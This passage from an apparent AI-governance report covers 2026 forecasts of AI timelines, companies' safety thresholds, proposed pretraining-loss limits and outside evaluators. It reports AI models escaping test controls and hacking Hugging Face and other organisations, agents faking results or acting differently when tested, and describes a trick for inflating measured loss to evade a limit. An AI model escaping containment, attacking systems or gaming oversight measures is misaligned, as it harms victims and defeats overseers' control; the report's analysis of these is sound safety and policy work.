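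Two other forecasts fall in between. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median forecast of 2040 for full automation (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Toby Ord's median is 2038 for "transformative" AI, which could take over the world and would at least double the pace of scientific progress.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast | Basis |
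|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | Extrapolations and a simulation |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 | Extrapolations and a simulation |
| Cotra | November 2026 | Superintelligence | Within a year if the speed-up compounds | Extrapolation from METR's report |
| Christiano | November 2026 | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year | Judgement |
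| Schulman | September 2026 | AI better than top experts at all computer work | 3 to 4 years | Judgement |
| Ord | July 2026 | Transformative AI | Median 2038 | Judgement |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 | Judgement |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AGI | Median 2047, if before 2100 | Poll |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | AGI | Median 2050, if before 2100 | Poll |

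### Why the dates differ

The wording of a question can move a forecast by decades. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 published AI researchers. They gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, and a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every occupation by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so most of this 69-year gap must come from how respondents understood the two questions.

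Differences in definition explain less of the gap between the 2026 forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute counts a system as AGI only if it beats a 90th-percentile professional at 90% or more of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also be on sale and cost no more than five times as much as human labour, and most of the panel must agree that it is AGI. A superhuman AI researcher needs to be good at only one job inside one company, so it could easily arrive years earlier. But top-expert-dominating AI has to match the very best experts, which requires more ability than the institute's AGI, and the AI Futures Project still expects it about 22 years before the panel's experts expect AGI.

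The two groups' dates differ partly because the AI Futures Project assumes that nobody slows AI down much, whereas the panel's dates should allow for wars, regulation and agreed pauses.

The panel also answered before the autumn's evidence appeared, and its experts have underestimated progress in the past. Its median expert expected the best model to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. METR measured 3.1 hours on 8 May, while the poll was still open. In Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on a hard programming benchmark to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. A model scored 33% soon after that survey closed.

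Not all forecasters have underestimated AI progress. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, people who made predictions for 2025 were about right on benchmarks. They underestimated revenue growth and overestimated public attention to AI, so public pressure may come too late for plans that depend on it.

Erdil has seen the autumn's evidence and has changed position a good deal. In an April 2025 interview with Patel, Erdil and a colleague expected AGI in about three decades, or around 2055. If the panel's experts saw the same evidence and moved to Erdil's 2040, the date of the poll would account for ten years of the 22-year gap. Price, sale and recognition would probably account for only a few more, leaving perhaps eight to ten years of real disagreement. This estimate is loose, partly because full automation may be a harder milestone than AGI.

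The disagreement is mostly about bottlenecks. Erdil doubts that AI could keep improving itself for long with a fixed supply of chips and real-world data. Kokotajlo accepts that today's models learn inefficiently, but expects that weakness to disappear quickly once AI does all the research. In the discussion that 张 describes, the three researchers suggested reasons why an explosion might not have happened by 2036. AI might excel at every benchmark and still struggle in the real world, or poor judgement might keep limiting it. Further progress might also need a new kind of learning system that current AI can't invent.

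Comparing medians makes this disagreement look larger than it is. Patel asked Erdil and Kokotajlo how likely it was that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil said about 20% and Kokotajlo more than 50%, and they agreed that the difference wasn't huge. When a forecast is spread over many decades, a modest change in the odds of an early arrival can move the median by ten years or more.

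Ord's forecast has an 80% interval from about three years to more than a hundred, and Ord thinks "we don't know" is a better summary than any single year. The number of abilities that AI still lacks is unclear, and past growth in computing power came partly from spending increases that can't continue forever. AI has also improved fastest where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and coding, whereas an AI learning to run a café would first have to run a huge number of cafés at a loss.

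*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts accounted for only about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts. The other half came from each expert's own uncertainty, so finding the right expert wouldn't remove the uncertainty.

### What experts think should be done

Experts agree more easily on good practice than on dates. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett et al., 2023) reports a survey of 51 leading experts, 55% of the 92 invited, on 50 statements about what AGI companies should do. Of those who replied, 98% agreed at least somewhat that companies should assess risks before deployment, test for dangerous capabilities and let outsiders audit their models. On average, respondents agreed with every statement. Such broad agreement does not help set priorities, because respondents did not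 have to choose between measures.

Recent surveys deal more directly with the transition. In the newsletter The Attack Surface, Severin Field described interviews with 25 researchers from leading companies and universities, 20 of whom ranked the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. "Slowing or stopping" could mean anything from a six-week delay to a permanent ban, so there may not be a majority for any particular measure.

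The answers also depend on who asks and how. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, half of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction, but only about 14% of the roughly 20,000 researchers invited took part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of a leading association of AI researchers, said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he declined because many questions assumed the existential-risk perspective. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey that asked more than 4,000 researchers an open question about what worried them most. Existential risk was not their main concern. The two results are compatible, because a person can believe there is a 5% chance of extinction and still worry more about misinformation.

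The Institute for Security and Technology surveyed 111 national security practitioners for *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026) and found them worried that policy was not ready. Nearly half had served in the Defense Department, and dozens saw at least a 10% chance of humans losing control of AI, according to DiMolfetta (2026). The survey was supported by the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause.

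The Council on Foreign Relations (July 2026), in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future*, reports what experts expect the world to look like in 2035. Only 5% expected domestic institutions to keep up with AI. Respondents saw a deal between the United States and China as the most likely route to a binding agreement, and more than 70% thought a serious accident was the most likely trigger for change. These predictions are not recommendations, but they strengthen the case for drafting an agreement before an accident, while there is still time to work out how to verify it.

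The expert panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* comes closest to a consensus about timing. The experts put the risk of an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity about five times higher if progress is rapid than if it is slow. Optimists and pessimists both attributed this to rapid progress leaving less time for policy and society to adapt, but they disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before such a catastrophe.

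### Choosing when the dates are in dispute

Ord compares the problem to living in a town near a volcano that some experts expect to erupt within a year and others in ten years or more. The town needs an evacuation plan in case the first group is right, and should start building earthworks to divert the lava in case the second group is. The mayor shouldn't pick the most convenient date just because the experts disagree.

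Suppose a government can afford only one of two measures, which cost the same. An emergency limit on research compute, which will lapse after 2028, is worth 10 points if superintelligence arrives by then and nothing otherwise. Training inspectors is worth 3 points no matter when superintelligence arrives. These values are invented, but Kokotajlo's and Erdil's answers to Patel give realistic odds of arrival by 2028, 50% and 20% respectively.

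| Choice | Value at 50% odds | Value at 20% odds |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency limit only | 5 | 2 |
| Inspectors only | 3 | 3 |
| Half the budget on each | 5.6 | 3.5 |

If the government can choose only one measure, the limit is better when the chance of superintelligence by the end of 2028 is above 30%. A minister who finds Kokotajlo and Erdil equally credible should use 35%, which makes the limit worth 3.5 points, slightly more than the inspectors. Choosing the inspectors loses 2 points if Kokotajlo is right, while choosing the limit loses 1 point if Erdil is right.

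The last row assumes that half the budget buys 70% of each measure's benefit, because the most useful steps come first. Splitting the money then beats either measure alone under both sets of odds, so Kokotajlo and Erdil could support the same budget without agreeing on the odds. Under these assumptions, a split is best if the chance of superintelligence by 2028 is between 13% and 70%. Someone who puts that chance at 5% would do better to spend everything on inspectors. If half the budget bought only half the benefit, splitting would never beat the better single measure.

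Some measures are useful on any timeline but work best early. For example, Christiano wants companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their model weights and research secrets from theft. That protection would still be valuable if it arrived in 2040, but it couldn't undo a theft in 2027.

Slow projects can also be worth starting even if they might finish too late. Ord estimates that the chance of AI arriving first might cut the expected value of a five-year project by a fifth, or even half. The project would still be a better choice than a quick one if it would otherwise achieve ten times as much. Ord therefore advises governments to make sure somebody is preparing for each plausible date, while individuals concentrate on the date for which they can do the most.

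## Thresholds set in advance and what happened when they were reached

A threshold commitment is a promise to take a stated action if AI reaches a stated ability or rate of progress. Open Philanthropy, which funds research on AI risk, points out that such promises suit people with very different beliefs about the pace of AI, because they take effect only if AI reaches the threshold. They are also an attempt to build the fire alarm that Yudkowsky thought AGI would never have. Sixteen AI companies signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

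### How a threshold commitment can fail

A full commitment specifies what will be measured, what level will trigger action, what the action will be, who decides whether the level has been reached, and how that person will be checked. For example, a company might promise to stop training larger models once AI does half of its research work, have its chief executive decide when that point has been reached, and let a regulator inspect the records.

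The indicator may stop working just when people need it. Kinniment and colleagues already find AI research abilities harder to measure. An indicator may also mean little to outsiders. Anthropic's internal capability index draws on hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private. According to *Epoch AI*, a set of notes on the research group of that name, nobody can compare the index's scores directly with the group's public ones.

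A threshold set too high is reached only after the danger has begun, while one set too low is reached when models are still harmless, which gives the company a good excuse to raise it. Outsiders can seldom tell whether a company that changes a threshold is correcting an honest mistake or escaping a promise.

The action may require a bigger sacrifice than the company is willing to make. It is easy to promise a pause when the threshold looks years away. By the time AI reaches it, the company may have billions of dollars in revenue and rivals a few months behind.

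The company that promised to act at a threshold usually also decides whether the threshold has been reached. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that nobody can rely on the AI industry to restrain itself, and notes that Amodei's worries have not led Anthropic to delay its share offering. Sincere beliefs can bias the decision as much as money can. *The Checklist*, an account of safety planning from inside Anthropic, argues that the company's ability to do safety work depends largely on its access to frontier technology, which gives anyone who believes it a safety reason not to stop.

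Outside checks are weak if nobody has to act on the results. Amodei compares embedded evaluators with bank supervisors. Karpf objects that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. METR can publish its findings about Anthropic, subject to the company's redactions, but it can't fine the company.

### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It set out AI Safety Levels, modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs (*Measuring Agent Capabilities and Anthropic's RSP*, 2025). The more dangerous a model's abilities, the stronger the protections it needed. Under the policy, if Anthropic's models became too dangerous for its existing protections, the company would pause training until the protections caught up.

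The first version of the policy required stronger protections if a model showed early signs that it could survive and copy itself without human help. Anthropic's October 2024 rewrite required only further tests in that case.

The first important test of a threshold came in May 2025, when Anthropic couldn't rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological or similar weapons. Anthropic kept its promise to apply the stricter protections of level 3, and did so without waiting to be certain. But about a week earlier it had made that promise easier to keep by narrowing the security part of level 3, so that the protections no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing the model.

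The third version, in February 2026, dropped the promise to pause unilaterally whenever protections fell short. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. It also separated what it would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do, and promised regular public reports on risk.

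That argument is reasonable, and Fudenberg and Koh's model describes conditions in which a firm that slows down alone does worse than one that keeps racing. But rivals could have ignored a pause in 2023 too, and the original promise was valuable mainly because it would apply when stopping was expensive. The promise Anthropic kept in 2025 required filters and better security, which cost money but let the company keep selling the model. One company's record can't prove a general rule, but it suggests that the cost of a promised action is a better predictor of whether a company will take it than the wording of the threshold.

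### The test for "dramatically accelerated" progress

Anthropic's policy also has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In the October 2024 version, the level was a year in which AI advanced as much as it had in two average years between 2018 and 2024. Cotra describes the test in the version that took effect in July 2026, which has two conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects overall progress in capabilities to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research.
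- This is plausibly because AI is automating the research, rather than because compute or other inputs are growing faster.

The new baseline is probably harder to double, since the fastest sustained rate is higher than the average. The second condition is fairly easy to meet, because the explanation only has to be plausible.

In early November 2026, Anthropic told investors in the filing for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. METR published its assessment the same week. Cotra compared the assessment with the policy and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

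Cotra's reading is more natural, though not certain. METR judged that progress had about doubled, mostly because of AI, and it measured this against a period of already fast progress, so the baseline was not unusually low. But its published interval includes speed-ups well below a doubling, so the public data alone can't show whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. Someone who agrees with Tadepalli that extra compute for experiments explains most of the acceleration could also deny that the second condition holds.

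Such arguments are hard to avoid when the indicator is a rate of progress, because evaluators can establish that rate only in hindsight. The words "or expects" should help because they allow Anthropic to act on a forecast, but in practice they also allow it to describe the threshold as imminent for as long as it likes.

On 30 November, about four weeks after the filing, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay its next pretraining run and wait 14 days before using new frontier models to improve later ones. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), he said the wait could grow over time. Amodei presents the measures as voluntary first steps towards legislation he wants, so it is unclear whether the threshold caused them or Anthropic would have taken them anyway. By the AI Futures Project's estimates, they would gain only days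 or weeks, a small response to an acceleration that Anthropic describes as dramatic in its own policy.

### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks

According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, developers' safety frameworks specify in advance which abilities would create intolerable risks without adequate safeguards. One example is the ability to help people with basic technical skills make and use biological weapons. Developers then test their models for these abilities.

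The three companies' levels for AI research are much harder to compare. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a "High" and a "Critical" level. A model is High if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. It is Critical if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets OpenAI produce new generations of models five times as fast as in 2024 for several months. High models need safeguards before release. At the Critical level, OpenAI would have to halt further development until it had worked out what safeguards would be enough.

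The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has one level for AI that substantially speeds up AI progress compared with the past and another for AI that can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI algorithms. Before release, the company reviews a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. The 2025 version extended this review to large internal deployments of models that reach either level.

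A company that had doubled its pace would therefore reach Anthropic's threshold if AI was the likely cause, and probably Google DeepMind's lower one, but it would be far from the fivefold speed-up that OpenAI uses as a test for its Critical level. That level requires the strictest action of the three, but at five times the 2024 pace, a company makes more than a year's worth of 2024 progress in three months. If OpenAI waited several months to confirm that the pace was sustained, it might halt too late. A model might meet the alternative test, being a superhuman research scientist, earlier, but people would have to agree that it qualified.

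OpenAI's framework also lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind warns in its framework that its measures will do much less good if other developers don't adopt similar ones. Both companies, like Anthropic, have left themselves room to respond to rivals, so the least careful developer can weaken the others' commitments. A limit that applied to all developers at once would avoid this.

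### Pretraining loss as a shared limit

Pachocki proposed such a limit in the November essay that released OpenAI's loss figures. Developers would agree not to cross a first limit, based on pretraining loss and other measurements, until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, programs that look for misbehaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Developers would then set further limits in the same way.

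The loss of OpenAI's models was about 0.99 at GPT-3.5, and they began solving open mathematical problems once it had fallen to about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at between 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know what they will be. At the pace METR measured for 2026, loss falls from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months, compared with almost three years at the earlier pace. Developers may therefore have very little time to agree on a first limit.

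OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and Greg Brockman developed the idea in an essay of 30 November. They want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. They also wrote that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September, "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI". The Rupture Brief notes that their essay names no outside verifier or government overseer. The proposal has an indicator and an action, but it needs an exact level, someone to decide and a check on that person.

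Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the figures but described three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. The most serious is that loss doesn't measure what models learn from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, 0.876 against about 0.902, but scored 137 on Anthropic's capability index, where o3 scored 149. A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, the more capable model. Mowshowitz notes that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A limit just below GPT-4's loss would have permitted most of the progress between them.

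A limit on loss is meant to make AI safer, but Kaplan also expects it to push developers towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be a more dangerous way to improve models. A model trained that way may learn to cheat if cheating earns a high score.

The remaining drawback is that companies can manipulate the number. A limit on loss gives a company a reason to make its model score badly, whereas the usual concern with benchmarks is that a model scores well because it has memorised the answers. Suppose a model reserves 10% of its probability for a meaningless token. Every correct token then gets nine-tenths of the probability it would have had, so the loss rises by −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. A model with a true loss of 0.66 would appear to have a loss of 0.765. The company could ignore the extra token when using the model and lose no ability.

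An auditor would easily catch that trick, but others might be subtler. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think auditors would need to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out hidden abilities. Some changes would also be hard to classify, such as training a model to predict several tokens at once for ordinary technical reasons. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, considers loss harder to manipulate than most plausible alternatives, though he agrees that a limit on pretraining alone is not enough.

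Comparing companies is an easier problem. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 900, but one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250. Their average losses per token are 0.90 and 0.72, so only the second appears to have crossed a limit of 0.76. Davidmanheim warns that an unadjusted limit would be unfair to Anthropic, because its models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove the difference. Each company tests its models on its own code, but Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily assemble a shared test.

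Larsen and colleagues are more worried that today's pretrained models may already be good enough for further training to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher, which might then build more capable AI despite the limit. Better pretraining methods would also accumulate unused, and spies could steal them or AI capabilities could jump suddenly when the limit ended. They still support the proposal because it would slow progress somewhat and give developers a common standard to improve.

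Kaplan would rather combine several measures, including a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up research. A company would find it harder to manipulate all of them. But the measures can disagree, as loss and capability scores already do, so a rule would have to specify which one prevails.

### Safety conditions or limits on inputs

Under Pachocki's plan and Anthropic's original policy, a developer may continue once it has shown that continuing is safe. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) calls such plans conditional and contrasts them with unconditional ones, such as a fixed cap on research compute throughout the transition. Amodei prefers to block models that reach capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security", while the AI Futures Project prefers compute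 caps.

The project published its main case against conditional plans on 30 November, the same day as Amodei's essay. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) considers a rule under which a company must, before deploying a model, convince outside auditors that the model will not cause harm or escape human control. If the auditors aren't convinced, the company must halt development until it has dealt with their concerns.

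Westover's most fundamental objection is that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgements with no principled basis while companies pressed them to approve models. The auditors would probably approve dangerous ones, and companies could then cite the approval as proof of safety.

Even if a company judged deployment perfectly, the rule wouldn't be enough, because it takes no account of security, and an undeployed model or the methods behind it can still be stolen. Westover compares the rule to a plan to brake only near the edge of a cliff, when the brakes may be weaker than the driver thinks. Slowing down now also gives rivals better evidence that a company is serious than promising to stop later. Anthropic's promise to pause, for example, lasted less than two and a half years.

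A strong argument for Amodei's approach is that an input limit only postpones the same judgement. Somebody must eventually decide when to lift the cap, and without a way to recognise a safe model they will have no better basis for deciding than Westover's auditors. A fixed cap also applies equally to careful and careless companies, so it gives them little reason to invest in safety. A conditional rule rewards a company for making its models safer, at least if the auditors can tell that they are safer. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, similarly describes pacing as going faster when security and resilience are adequate and slower when they aren't, though he adds that nobody has settled how to do this. Gan's finding that the amount of safety work matters far more than delay gives Amodei's approach some support, but only if companies do that work and it succeeds.

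Westover accepts part of the reply. He wants risk assessment to inform the pace of AI, and would use input limits as a stopgap while researchers develop a proper science of risk assessment. He suggests, among other things, banning companies from doing AI research with any model made in the previous six months. Lifland agrees that governments should be able to block dangerous models, though he expects their decisions to be contentious.

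The two approaches also need many of the same enforcement tools. If a company fails a safety condition, somebody has to stop its training or research, which is a limit on inputs. Lifland argues that inspectors must be able to account for all of the company's compute, because otherwise the company could continue in a data centre they don't know about. A government could build these tools before choosing between the two approaches.

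Caps and thresholds differ most when the evidence is unclear, as it was in November 2026, when Anthropic and Cotra read the same threshold differently. In discussing promises to pause if rivals do the same, Irving (2026) observes in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that companies tend not to act on ambiguous evidence. While people argued about whether it was safe to go faster, a cap already in force would keep slowing research, whereas research would continue at full speed under a threshold that had not officially been reached.

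## What companies have disclosed, opened to inspection and held back

Outsiders need facts to judge whether a company has reached a threshold, and a few companies hold most of those facts. In 2026 those companies disclosed several accidents, let outside evaluators into their offices and held back some of their models. Rivals quickly made similar disclosures, but they allowed only a weaker form of inspection, and they were least likely to copy the decision to hold back models.

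### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software, with fewer safeguards than it uses for customers. The models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

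Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and on 21 July the company said publicly that its models were responsible. One of its teams had seen agents misbehaving in late May, about six weeks before the attack, but the warning didn't reach the people who needed it. The people who handled a related outage in early July didn't realise how serious the problem was, so testing resumed.

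OpenAI described the attack at a security conference on 5 August and published a 37-page technical account on 26 August. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, released a 91-page analysis the same day, according to Fortune (2026). Two METR staff and Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt had spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions except where the report notes it. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR took no payment from OpenAI for the work.

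However, OpenAI had asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. They could explain how the agents worked together that week, but the public still has only OpenAI's account of why nobody acted on the warning in May.

In later tests, OpenAI found that its models were more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. It also found that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face. But OpenAI had left these protections off during the July tests. It has since improved its monitoring with the benefit of hindsight, so the monitors might do worse against a kind of attack that nobody has studied yet.

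In response to the announcement, Anthropic searched the records of its hacking tests, and nine days later it reported that Claude models had got into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributes the breaches to a misconfigured test environment, run by a contractor, that had left the models connected to the internet. The company stopped all its hacking tests on the day it found the first suspicious records and urged other developers to search theirs, according to SecurityBrief US. Meta soon disclosed that one of its models had attacked another company's infrastructure during testing, according to TechRadar's *Why are so many AI models going 'rogue'?* METR has documented 44 cases of AI agents from major developers defying their users' intentions, escaping test environments or faking results, according to The Decoder's *After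 Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

Anthropic's search is the clearest evidence that disclosure can make a rival safer. It also fits Bostrom's view that openness about safety does the most good, since a rival learns little about building better models from hearing that a test environment leaked. In Ding's model, a warning can prompt rivals to speed up. There is no public sign that this one did, though such an effect would be hard to detect.

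The incident is weaker evidence that companies will volunteer bad news. Hugging Face had already made the break-in public, so OpenAI would have had trouble hiding its part for long. Anthropic had more choice about whether to disclose, because it went looking for incidents and published what it found.

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said the attack proved that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret", as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports. Delangue's business depends on people sharing AI openly. The incident shows that a developer can miss what its own models are doing until after the victim has noticed, but it doesn't show that developers should share model weights.

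### What inspectors can see and say

Outside evaluators used to test most models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Pre-release tests also can't show whether a company's monitors cover every use of a model, and a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Apollo does this kind of work and would gain from wider access, but the incident supports its argument.

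On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given METR staff roughly the same access as employees. Six of them work in its offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's conclusions (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*). METR is free to tell readers when Anthropic has redacted something and whether a finding depended on the redacted material. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, but they have less access and narrower rights to publish.

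Sam Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would give evaluators employee-level access too. In November the company announced agreements with four groups, which it describes in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They include Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models.

| Evaluator | Host | What it examines | Limits on publishing |
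|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks from its models and research, with employee-like access | Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in its largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models undermine human control, and whether anyone would notice | As for METR at OpenAI; OpenAI must confirm what staff say, unless Apollo can establish it independently |
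| Transluce | OpenAI | How well its tests detect deception and cheating | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its staff will not have access comparable to an employee's. They will spend six weeks with a handful of models, and OpenAI must approve each of them. OpenAI also decides whether to grant requests for more access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

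The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most worrying term, because such a model drove the Hugging Face attack. If Transluce found the same behaviour in a similar model, it could tell the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full report, but it could not tell the public. Transluce therefore has less freedom to publish than METR had when investigating the incident, since METR was able to publish its findings about the July model.

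Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. If an employee told the team about a warning that managers had overlooked, like the one in May, but OpenAI refused to confirm it and Apollo couldn't establish it another way, Apollo could report the refusal but not the warning. EconoTimes reported on 4 December, in *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, that OpenAI's limits on access might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite answer.

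NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the pilot much more restrictive than Altman had promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators and notes that OpenAI let them in voluntarily. But Mowshowitz agrees that OpenAI has not kept the promise, and thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work. OpenAI calls these agreements a first phase, and Transluce expects broader access in early 2027.

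Evaluators have tried to avoid depending on the companies for money, unlike ordinary auditors, who are usually paid by the company they audit and may fear losing its business. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace. METR also takes no payment for such work, and it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

METR's ties to AI companies go beyond money. By its own account, some of its staff have strong social ties to people at these companies, and it works in a building that also hosts some of the companies' staff. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too close to Anthropic and too small, and that Anthropic can take away any power it has. Gyges thinks accountants with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. METR has since contradicted Anthropic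 in public, which suggests that these ties haven't silenced it. But Anthropic could still end the arrangement, and METR could only complain.

Anthropic's August risk report provides the best example of what an inspector can add. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the company's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and it added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. Nobody could have learned this from the public version. METR, which had read both, suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR also agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low.

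Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence in METR's assessment of the company's research speed. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and noted that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing secrets. It also found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second group could read the same material and report whether it agreed with METR, without publishing any more of the evidence.

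### How much time delayed releases gave

OpenAI delayed a release as early as 2019. In February it announced GPT-2, a model that could write fairly convincing prose, but released only a small version because it feared that people would use the full one to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November. By August, two computer science graduates from Brown University had published a copy of about the same size, trained with roughly $50,000 of computing. The software company Salesforce released a slightly larger model in September. The nine-month delay therefore held back the technology for only about six months.

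When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The copy had been available for months by then, so the danger was probably smaller than OpenAI had feared, though its caution may also have helped. Leading companies later made a habit of keeping their best models' weights private, but they also had a commercial reason to, so little of that change can be credited to GPT-2.

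Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of a leap in the model's hacking ability. It gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. These organisations therefore had about two months before the public could use a comparable model, and longer before anyone could use one without such safeguards.

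It is unclear how much they gained from those two months. In a June 2026 review, Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was uncertain. Defenders have to find a flaw before they can fix it, whereas knowing which flaws attackers could exploit mainly helps them decide which to fix first.

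Rivals were close behind. By July, OpenAI's models were finding unknown flaws and combining them to break into Hugging Face. In August OpenAI warned that open-source models would soon reach similar abilities. On 4 November the Chinese developer Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to The Next Web, Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The model's predecessor had scored 33%. These scores don't prove that the model matches Mythos Preview, but defenders should probably plan for a head start of months rather than years.

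OpenAI took a somewhat similar step in August, when it slowed work on its Astra model because of the model's hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests this might be the first time a frontier developer committed to slowing one of its own models for that reason. The Hugging Face attack happened only weeks earlier, so OpenAI may have been responding more to its own experience than to Anthropic's example. By December the public was using a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra.

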